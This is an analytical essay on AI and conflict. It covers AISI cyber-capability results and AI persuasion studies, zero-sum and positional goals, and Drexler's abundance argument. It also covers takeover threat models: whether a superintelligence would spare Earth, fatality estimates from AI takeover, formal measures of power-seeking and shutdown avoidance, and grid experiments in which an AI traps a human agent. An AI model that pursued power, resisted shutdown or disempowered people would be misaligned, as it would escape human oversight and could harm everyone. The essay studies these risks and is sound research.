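
AI has recently become much better at attacking computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April, succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks this task would take people about 20 hours.

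Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May, a newer version of Claude Mythos had succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next models beat that trend too. It wasn't clear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

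In terms of the flaw model, these results show that the attacker's side is improving quickly, but not that attackers are winning. The tests didn't measure how many flaws defenders would find with Mythos Preview, or how quickly they would fix them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and Mythos Preview wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that it can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

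The institute also expects AI to bring major improvements in defence. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by announcing Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity effort, alongside Mythos Preview and giving them early access to the model. Shah notes that Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release.

In the flaw model, a head start could help the defender. Suppose both sides begin with a *p* of 0.1, and early access to a better tool raises the defender's to 0.9. The attacker's chance of success falls from 61 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the attacker later gets an equally good tool and the defender has made no further progress, the attacker's chance returns to 61 per cent. But if the defender has used the time to find and fix 99 per cent of the flaws, the attacker's chance is about 9 per cent even with the new tool.

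A head start therefore does lasting good only if defenders use it to fix nearly everything. This may be possible for a large company that controls its own software. It will be much harder for a hospital or a small business that rarely installs updates. The institute's advice to organisations includes basics such as regular security updates and access controls.

### Evidence from persuasion

Persuasion also helps both friendly and hostile goals, but its targets can't simply install a fix. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations.

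AI changed people's views on British political issues more than every group of humans did. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points on a 100-point scale. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

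The persuasive ability that helps a children's charity campaign could also help a scammer ask for money or a government spread propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a persuader made, and that the number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total. People were also bad at noticing false claims. If this holds outside the experiments, being right gives a persuader little natural advantage.

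AI's advantage seemed to come mainly from the amount of information it could provide. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that it wasn't winning through a deeper understanding of people. A listener's own AI might therefore be a defence, because it could check claims as quickly as the persuader's AI made them. The experiments didn't test this defence or have two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person, so they can't show how far equal persuaders would cancel each other out.

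Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer organisations. It could also strengthen those with the most money, or the companies that decide which positions their AI will argue for. That would favour some values over others even if everyone had the same access.

Most of the effect on people's political views wore off. Among those the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading limits how much a single conversation can affect an election several months away, although a campaign could keep talking to the same voters. It offers less protection against scams, because victims who change their minds may not get their money back.

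## What makes goals zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the players never both prefer one outcome to another. Stealing a car radio doesn't meet this condition, although people often call theft zero-sum because the thief gains exactly what the owner loses. Both the thief and the owner would rather the thief opened the door than smashed the window, since smashing it makes noise and replacing it costs money.

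### The exact condition

Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if no change of strategies can help one player without hurting the other. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that every such game is a zero-sum game in disguise. If u and v are the two players' payoffs, then

v = −λu + μ, where λ is greater than 0.

If one player's payoff is plotted against the other's, all the possible outcomes lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. Rescaling one player's payoffs by one constant and shifting them by another makes the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. The idea goes back to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, but Adler and colleagues could find no published proof. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) has since proved a more general version.

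The theorem assumes that players can choose at random. Two players can rank every definite outcome in opposite orders and still agree about some gambles. Suppose Ann likes a shared room at 18 degrees and Ben likes it at 22, and each one's discomfort is the square of the distance from their favourite temperature. Ann prefers 18 to 20 and 20 to 22, while Ben's ranking is the reverse. But if Ann tosses a coin to choose between 18 and 22, each has an average discomfort of 8, compared with 4 at 20 degrees. Both prefer 20 degrees to the coin toss, so the game isn't zero-sum.

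The payoffs in the theorem are utilities, not amounts of money or land. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, explains why this matters with a game in which Alice and Bob each say "heads" or "tails" at the same time. Alice wins if they match, and Bob wins if they don't. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. If we multiply Alice's payoffs by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but the game hasn't changed, because the scale of a player's utility is arbitrary.

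Demski therefore prefers to ask whether any possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. If there isn't one, he calls the game "completely adversarial". For contests over resources, readers of his post suggested naming the resource, as in "zero-sum in political power". An election gives out a fixed number of seats, but one winner may govern better than another for nearly everyone. A politician who confuses the two ideas might block a policy that would help both parties' voters, assuming that whatever hurts the other side must help their own.

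"Positive-sum" and "negative-sum" also require a baseline. One of Demski's readers imagines two people arm-wrestling for a chocolate bar. The match is zero-sum if they would otherwise have split the bar, positive-sum if neither would have had one, and negative-sum if each would have had a whole one.

With three or more players, we can infer very little from a constant total about whether any two of them are in conflict. Demski points out that any two-player game can become part of a three-player zero-sum game. We can add a bystander who loses whatever the other two gain between them, even if those two agree about everything.

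### Sharing a fixed stock

Agents can conflict because they need the same rival resource, want the same rank, or want opposite things to be true. More resources help mainly with conflicts over resources, and how much they help depends on how much each agent can use.

Suppose two agents share 100 units of land. The monument-building sect has a linear goal, because it values the hundredth unit as much as the first. A village has a satiable goal, because it needs one unit to grow its food and has no use for more. If the village holds 30 units, it can give 29 to the sect and still fully meet its goal. They conflict only over the one unit the village needs. If the land grows to 10,000 units, they still conflict over one unit, but it is now 0.01 per cent of the land instead of 1 per cent.

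Now suppose a second sect replaces the village and wants as many of its own monuments as possible. Each unit of land one sect gets is a unit the other loses, so their payoffs always add up to 100. Dividing the land is zero-sum, and it would still be zero-sum with 10,000 units.

| Agents | Stock | Units in dispute | Share of stock in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear, one needing 1 unit | 100 | 1 | 1% |
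| One linear, one needing 1 unit | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Two linear | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Two linear | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Two needing 1 unit each | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Two needing 1 unit each | 100 | 0 | 0% |

When resources are scarce, satiable goals can cause conflicts as severe as those caused by linear goals. If two villages each need one unit of a resource and there is only one unit, they compete for all of it. Unlike the two sects, though, they have no reason to compete once there is enough for both.

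Both sects would still welcome a larger stock, since half of 10,000 units is much better than all of 100. Both could also lose if a war ruined the land. So even linear agents have reasons to cooperate to enlarge and protect the stock, although they disagree completely about how to divide it.

Growth can also make a linear agent more willing to fight. Suppose a scheme uses resources worth 50 units of land and would transfer a tenth of all the land from one sect to the other. With 100 units of land in total, the scheme gains 10 units, which is less than it uses. With 10,000, it gains 1,000. This assumes that the scheme uses the same amount of resources in both cases. If that amount rose in proportion to the land, the scheme would still not be worthwhile.

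### Feeding everyone

Feeding everyone alive is a satiable goal that takes fairly little energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion people therefore need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food wastes most of the light, but even if crops turned only a thousandth of it into edible food, feeding everyone would take about half a per cent of Earth's sunlight.

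Maximising the number of monuments, or of any other object, has no such stopping point. A builder with enough material for a trillion monuments could still use more. In a world with plenty of energy, someone who wants to feed everyone and someone who wants as many monuments as possible could each get almost everything they want, but two people who each want as many monuments as possible, in different designs, could not.

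A goal's wording can determine whether it is satiable or linear. "Feed everyone alive" is satiable, but "feed as many people as possible" is linear if each extra person counts equally, because someone pursuing it could keep creating more people to feed. Two charities with these similar-sounding goals could therefore behave very differently if they had access to a whole solar system.

A satiable agent may also want extra resources for security. Suppose one unit of resources feeds the village but leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and each further unit, spent on guards and grain stores, cuts the remaining risk by nine-tenths. A second unit lowers the risk to 1 per cent and a third to 0.1 per cent. The village always has some use for another unit, but the sixth would reduce the risk of disaster by less than one in 10,000. The village would probably give up that unit for very little. If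 it had to defend itself against a sect that was also growing, it might need far more units.

### Positional goals

Two agents who both want to be the richest can't both succeed, however many resources there are. The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of scarcity in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *Note Biografiche*, a short biography with reflections by two of his sons, quotes his definition of the positional economy, which covers things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that become crowded as more people use them. Hirsch contrasted this with the material economy, where output can keep growing as people become more productive.

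In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership. Not everyone can be president of the company or have tickets to the Super Bowl, as the encyclopedia entry *positional economy* points out.

Hirsch's category is broader than rank, and technology could relieve some of the scarcity he describes. For example, a new tunnel can make a crowded road quieter. Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt painting as an example of a positional good. A perfect copy might satisfy someone who just wants to look at the painting, but not a collector who wants to own something nobody else has. No invention can remove the conflict over rank itself, because two people can't each be richer than the other.

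Suppose two agents each care only about being richer than the other. The richer one scores 1 and the poorer one 0, so their scores add up to 1 whether they own 100 units between them or 10,000. They may also have a reason to destroy wealth, since an agent with 45 units can overtake a rival with 55 by burning 11 of the rival's. An agent whose utility is linear in its own wealth wouldn't gain anything directly from doing this, because it would still have 45.

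Economists disagree about how harmful these contests are. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that they become more prominent as societies get richer and meet people's basic needs, so rich societies may be less peaceful than many people assume. But Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, thinks competition for goods such as a desirable location helps spread the benefits of growth, whereas Hirsch considered it wasteful. Nye is more likely to be right about contests in which people compete by producing things that others want to buy than about contests that people can win by sabotage.

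Few goods are purely positional. Hirsch's son Donald observes that a degree helps its holder get ahead of other applicants, but a better-educated workforce can also make everyone more prosperous. If everyone in a country gets an extra year of schooling, their ranks could stay the same while the country ends up with better engineers. People might still study longer than their jobs require because each wants to stay ahead.

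There are also many rankings, so two people who each want to be the best can both succeed if they care about different ones. One can be the best pianist in town and the other the best gardener. The conflict is hardest to escape when everyone cares about the same ranking, such as military strength.

### Opposite preferences about the same fact

Some agents are opponents even though neither wants anything the other owns. Suppose one group wants a monument on a particular hill and another wants that hill to stay bare. Giving each group 100 more hills doesn't help, because both care about this one. Extra resources also wouldn't resolve the conflict between the health team and the saboteur from earlier, who disagree about whether people should get infected. Abundance may even make such conflicts worse, because both sides have more resources to use against each other.

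The two groups' payoffs are constant-sum if the hill is all they care about and the monument either exists or doesn't. If they also care about other things, they may be able to compromise. The builders might accept a smaller monument, or leave the hill alone in exchange for a site they like almost as much. A compromise changes what each side gets, but they still want opposite things for the hill.

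Many real disputes have several of these causes at once. Two countries might both claim a border province because they need its farmland, because each wants to be the strongest power in the region, and because they disagree on religious grounds about who should control a shrine there. Cheap food could make the farmland less important, but it wouldn't resolve the other two conflicts.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

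Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, is hopeful that expected abundance can reduce conflict. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers two actors who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. He then asks what happens if advanced AI makes the total much larger.

Drexler assumes diminishing returns to resources. On the logarithmic scale he uses, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If total resources grow by 50 per cent, two actors can both gain, but each has a strong incentive to grab 90 per cent of the total. If they grow 1,000-fold, he thinks this incentive is weak, because half of the new total is a huge improvement and 90 per cent is only slightly better.

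Drexler acknowledges a difficulty with this argument. On a strictly logarithmic scale, the gain from having 90 per cent rather than 50 per cent is the same however large the total is. He replies that people judge outcomes from where they are now. Someone with $100,000 a year to spend would usually care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

The argument holds without this claim about psychology if fighting puts the growth at risk. Suppose two actors start with equal resources. Each can accept half of the larger total or try to seize 90 per cent of it. If the attempt fails, nothing grows and both keep what they started with. With 1,000-fold growth, accepting half multiplies an actor's resources by 1,000, while a successful grab multiplies them by 1,800. The logarithms of these numbers are about 6.9 and 7.5, so the grab is worthwhile only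 if it has at least a 92 per cent chance of success. The table compares this with other goals.

| What the actor values | Chance of success needed, 50% growth | Chance of success needed, 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, on a logarithmic scale | 41% | 92% |
| Resources, on a linear scale | 29% | 56% |
| Only being richer than the other | Any chance | Any chance |

Expected abundance makes the logarithmic actor much more cautious. The linear actor also becomes more cautious because it has more to lose, but its figure never rises above about 56 per cent, however much the total grows. The actor who cares only about being richer than the other has nothing to lose, since sharing the growth equally and failing to grab it both leave the two actors level. The argument therefore works well for people who mainly want a comfortable life, but much less well for an AI system that wants as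 many monuments as possible or a ruler who wants to be the most powerful.

It also matters whether actors consider growth all at once or one round at a time. Increasing resources 1,000-fold takes about 17 rounds of 50 per cent growth. If the actors start each round with equal resources and think only about that round, a logarithmic actor needs just a 41 per cent chance of success each time. This is why Drexler insists that decision-makers must understand the prospect in advance and treat it as a single choice. Governments that respond to growth one year at a time might never feel much of the effect.

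Drexler argues that abundance should further reduce conflict because some desires can be fully satisfied and non-rival goods such as information are becoming more important. He thinks it can also soften rivalry over status somewhat, since everyone can live well even when wealth is very unequal. But he concedes that a desire for power over other people remains a problem. His argument also relies on the claim that actors with unequal resources can still defend themselves, which he says needs more investigation. If they can't, even an actor with modest wants would have reason to worry about its share of resources.

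### Sparing Earth a little sunlight

A superintelligence with access to the whole solar system would be an extreme test of whether abundance prevents conflict. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that such a system would leave Earth alone because there is so much else to use. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues against this, using the example of a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for that light to reach Earth would reduce the energy collected by the same fraction.

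Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over. Similarly, a linear agent with no other reason to spare Earth would do slightly better by taking the light. The conflict is the same as the one between the sect and the village, except that the disputed unit is now less than a billionth of the total.

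The argument applies only if the superintelligence always has a use for more energy, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect this. A company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. An AI that preferred an easy life might still build a tireless successor to serve it. And if an AI has many goals, it is enough for one of them to always benefit from more energy, because the AI will use whatever is left over from the others on that goal.

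These reasons make linear behaviour plausible, but they don't prove that every superintelligence would behave this way. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require that, because if several existed and only one wanted all the light, the rest would have to stop it.

### Would slight concern be enough?

If an AI has many goals, one of them might be to keep people alive. A discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* attributes the best-known version of this argument to Christiano, who has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to us. Shulman largely agrees with him. By Yudkowsky's estimate, an AI that devoted one billionth of its resources to human survival would be setting aside more than twice what it needed to leave Earth its sunlight.

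Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about humanity could keep it alive with a small share of its resources. He says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", and that whether he wants to matters far more than his $170 billion. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI want to preserve humanity. The two sides therefore disagree about how likely an AI is to care at all.

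Critics in the discussion also object to the comparison with Arnault because he has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the example. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that Arnault chooses his own causes and has no reason to choose you. An AI could likewise prefer countless causes to humanity, including the welfare of other AI systems. Another critic points out that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. That is a good point about human generosity, but it's less clear that an AI would see the difference.

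Sparing Earth could also require the AI to give up much more than the sunlight that reaches the planet. Earth contains about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, so if the AI wanted to use the planets as building material, it would be giving up a share about five million times larger. One commenter distinguishes "caring a little" from "caring enough" for this reason. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources wouldn't spare Earth in that case, though it might be able to provide a small artificial habitat for Earth's inhabitants.

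The AI would also have to care about the right thing. Several commenters worry that it might value something that only resembles human life, such as a simulation of part of a brain, or keep people as pets. Slight concern for people's own wishes would help us while requiring the AI to give up little, but we might not benefit at all if it cared about a distorted version of humanity instead.

### Would a small payment be enough?

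People could instead try to buy the sunlight. Some cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both countries will go on existing. It didn't protect horses once cars could do their work, because keeping a horse alive was not always worth the cost of its hay. To buy their sunlight, people would have to offer something that the AI values more than the light and can't get another way with fewer resources.

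Sparing humanity would take so few resources that a superintelligence might do it for the chance of a reward from someone else. One commenter compares humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. The owner might keep it in case a buyer turns up, and a superintelligence might spare people in case it later meets an alien civilisation that values them. The commenter adds that destroying its creators could make the AI look untrustworthy to future trading partners. Another participant doubts this, because betraying someone who can't retaliate is weak evidence of how an agent would treat an equal. Both arguments for sparing people depend on the AI thinking it might meet such aliens, but a small chance would be enough to justify such a small use of resources.

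The AI would also gain very little by taking the light. If people could resist even slightly, the light might not be worth the effort of overcoming them. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar argument about killing people for their atoms. A defender of the essay replies that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before they had time to respond. If so, resistance would add almost nothing to the effort required.

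*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AI systems took over, but that human extinction seems unlikely. It calls its reasoning low-effort and very speculative. The two conclusions are compatible because an AI willing to leave enough sunlight for a few people after it had won might still kill many others while fighting for control.

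## Whether power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter

An AI system could fight people for control without objecting to any of their goals, because control is useful for almost anything the system might want. The likelihood of such a fight depends partly on whether one agent can gain power without another losing it. Alex Turner and other researchers have tried to answer this question by defining power formally, and one result suggests that power gets scarcer as agents get smarter.

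### One agent's power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals, while someone in handcuffs has very little power. Their formal measure, which they write in capitals, depends on the agent's current state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

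R is a goal, written as a reward for each state the agent could be in. V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from *s* onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. E averages over all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

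Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, and the reward for that state averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one. The higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its POWER would be 9/10, and a tenth state would add less than 0.01.

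These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by swapping the rewards among the states. If one state offers copies of all the options that another offers, it has at least as much POWER under most of these swaps. They prove that, in many environments, for most goals it is therefore best to keep options open, which includes not being switched off. The main results are about agents that act perfectly, and they leave extending them to trained AI systems for future work.

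POWER is an average over goals, so it can differ from what people usually mean by power. A machine that could make paperclips very well but do nothing else would have little POWER. POWER is closer to flexible influence, which its holder can decide how to use later. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, suggests that an agent set on making paperclips would first build up POWER and then use it up. Steel, for example, is useful for many goals, but much less so once the agent has bent it into paperclips.

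### Several agents

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, with Turner as his mentor, extended the measure to several agents. How much you can achieve on a team project depends on whether your colleagues follow your suggestions, ignore them or sabotage you. Stavrianos's definition therefore holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and asks how well one player could do:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

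Here t is player i's randomly assigned goal, a is an action, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and f gives player i's expected reward. A player's POWER is the average reward it would get by choosing the best action for each goal it might have, if the other players kept their strategies unchanged.

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always total *c*, their POWER adds up to at least *c*. It adds up to exactly *c* if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each is already responding as well as possible to the others.

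The proof starts from the fact that a player's strategy can't earn more than its best response would, so each player's POWER is at least its expected reward. Summed over all players, POWER is therefore at least the total expected reward, which is *c* in a constant-sum game. If any player does worse than its best response would, its POWER exceeds its expected reward, and total POWER exceeds *c* by the sum of these differences.

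### Matching pennies

Alice and Bob's heads-or-tails game from earlier is usually called matching pennies. Alice gets 1 if their choices match, Bob gets 1 if they don't, and the loser gets 0, so *c* is 1.

Suppose both always say heads. Alice wins every round, so her POWER is 1. Bob never wins, but he could win every round by switching to tails, so his POWER is also 1. The table shows how their total POWER changes when they use other strategies.

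| Alice says heads | Bob says heads | Alice wins | Bob wins | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both players say heads 75 per cent of the time, either could win 75 per cent of rounds by exploiting the other's habit. When both say heads 50 per cent of the time, neither has a habit to exploit, and total POWER falls to its minimum of 1. Skilled players make fewer mistakes that their opponents can exploit. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

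The total can rise along the way, though. Suppose both players start by saying heads 75 per cent of the time, and Alice notices that Bob favours heads. Her best response is to say heads every time, which raises her chance of winning from 62.5 to 75 per cent. But she is now completely predictable, so Bob's POWER rises to 1 and the total goes up from 1.5 to 1.75. An agent that gets better at beating a particular rival may create a new weakness of its own. The theorem guarantees the minimum only once nobody is making mistakes.

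One reader of Stavrianos's article found it odd that players' total power should be greater when they all play worse. Either of two chess beginners could win by suddenly playing perfectly, but they can't both win. The reader suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. By that measure, Alice and Bob each have half the power whether they both say heads 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, so power doesn't become scarcer as they improve together.

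Holding the other players' behaviour fixed also leaves out the power to change that behaviour. Another reader gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $10,000 for a used car and a seller who would accept $5,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, he gives up options, but the seller's best response is now to accept his price.

### Where the conflict comes from

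The theorem assumes that the players are in conflict, so it can't show that smarter agents will come into conflict. Suppose we change the rules of matching pennies so that Alice and Bob both get 1 when they match. If each chooses at random, each has a POWER of 0.5, for a total of 1. If they get smarter and learn to say heads every time, their total POWER rises to 2, and neither is making a mistake.

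Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would all have the maximum possible POWER. This is true of Alice and Bob only if they coordinate. Both players choosing at random is also a Nash equilibrium in the new game, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the constant-sum theorem as a limiting case and hypothesises a more general relationship between how well agents' interests agree and how scarce power is.

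Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce at all. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rival when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to work out exactly when power is rival.

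Even between opponents, power can be scarce in Stavrianos's sense when resources are plentiful. Perfect play brings the total POWER of the two monument-building sects from earlier down to 100 if they divide 100 units of land, but only to 10,000 if greater intelligence gives them access to 10,000 units.

### Agents on a grid

Harris used computer experiments in 2022 to test whether agents would compete for power even if their goals were unrelated. The agents moved around a grid one cell at a time. A lone agent had more POWER in the middle of the grid than in a corner, because it could reach the other cells sooner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. When the agent gave more weight to distant rewards, its POWER became concentrated in a few central cells. Harris thought this hinted at competition, since several agents might want those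 cells.

Harris then added a second agent, with one representing a human and the other an AI. Each agent had a random reward for every pair of positions. The human learned the best policy for its own rewards while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn its best response. After repeating this with many sets of rewards, Harris calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A correlation near 1 means the positions that give one agent a lot of POWER also tend to give the other a lot, and a negative correlation means they tend to give the other less.

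On a three-by-three grid, when the human and the AI had identical goals, their POWER had a correlation of exactly 1 across the 81 pairs of positions. The human even had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), apparently because the AI pursued their shared goal more effectively. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Harris calls this pattern, in which agents with unrelated goals value opposite positions, "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The opposition disappeared once the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2.

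The goals were unrelated only in a statistical sense, because each agent's rewards depended on where both agents were. Whenever the AI moved, the human faced a completely different set of rewards. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither would have had any reason to interfere with the other, since they could pass through each other freely. The experiment is therefore like two people with different tastes furnishing the same room, who will probably compete even though neither set out to oppose the other.

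### The blocked corridor

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, repeated the experiment in a maze with 31 cells, using only unrelated goals. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) with far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99). At 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for 1 per cent of its value, while at 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent. They also tested a rule that prevented the agents from occupying the same cell. The table gives the correlations between the two agents' POWER.

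| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they were adjacent and so did better apart. It made the far-sighted agents more opposed. The maze had a dead-end corridor, and the AI could trap the human inside by standing at the entrance. The AI had most POWER when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Evidence of this advantage appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

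These results support the idea that agents can become rivals over means when neither objects to the other's ends, but they are weaker evidence on whether greater intelligence makes this worse. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents looked. Far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones when they could share cells, and equally opposed when they couldn't. A correlation also doesn't measure how much is at stake. In one comparison from the maze where agents could share cells, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction reduced the human's POWER by about 4 per cent, from 0.680 to 0.653.

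The AI was also dominant in every experiment, because it learned its policy after the human had stopped learning and the human could never respond. Harris and Suo chose this setup because they expect powerful AI to learn much faster than people, but it makes the experiments a poor test of what happens when two capable agents both improve. When the goals were unrelated and the agents could share cells, the AI's POWER depended very little on the human's position, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy so well.

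Freezing the human's policy also changes what POWER means. Stavrianos's version measures how well a player could do with its best response, while Harris's version measures how well the human does with its old policy. If Bob keeps saying heads and Alice learns to match him, his POWER is 1 by Stavrianos's definition and 0 by Harris's. The human's low scores in the maze therefore partly reflect its inability to adapt.

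Harris presents the findings as "anecdotal examples", not a systematic study. Harris ran hundreds of experiments and published a handful, and early tests suggested that the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning.

### Turner's warning about reward

Turner now has doubts about the framework behind the theorem. He warns at the top of his website's copy of Stavrianos's article that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he considers a serious misconception about how AI works. He argues that rewards in training mostly determine how strongly each example changes the system. A model rewarded for winning at matching pennies may have learned to choose at random without having winning as a goal.

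The theorem still holds for any players who actually pursue their payoffs. The warning doesn't affect the grid experiments either, because Harris used policies that were optimal for the rewards, so the rewards fully explained what the agents did. But training two AI systems on a constant-sum game doesn't imply that they will be rivals in the outside world.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

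Tarsney doubts that the usefulness of power helps us much in predicting what an agent with unknown goals will do. His argument works with any number of possible outcomes above two. Suppose there are four, and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

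An agent that likes every outcome but one should rule out the bad outcome, since this guarantees success, while boosting a good outcome would succeed only 5/6 of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome should boost that outcome's probability to 1/2, since ruling out another would give it a probability of only 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option an unknown agent will probably choose. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can avoid this problem.

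An average like Turner's gives every situation a score, but it can hide disagreement between agents. If the agent's utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, both options are worth exactly 0.6 on average, even though the two agents would make opposite choices.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome they want. Both kinds of agent would want this power unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would sacrifice too much. In a world with many powerful agents, where none has a good chance of such power, he thinks the usefulness of power may predict fairly little about their behavior. The exception matters for conflict because power-seeking is easiest to predict when agents have the most to fear from each other, since two agents that want incompatible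 things can't both achieve them.

### From useful to pursued

People often limit what they will do to get things they find useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might recognise that disabling a rival would help with one of its goals, but refrain because of another. To predict that AI will permanently disempower humanity, we would need to show that many AI systems would go that far in pursuing power, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful to them.

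Thorstad focuses on an argument by Turner and colleagues, which starts with avoiding shutdown and ends with a conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They argue that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour staying on, because staying on leads to many states, while being switched off is a single state.

Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there. If that's right, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But if most agents wouldn't go there, because its states are all much alike, then counting states is weak evidence about shutdown too.

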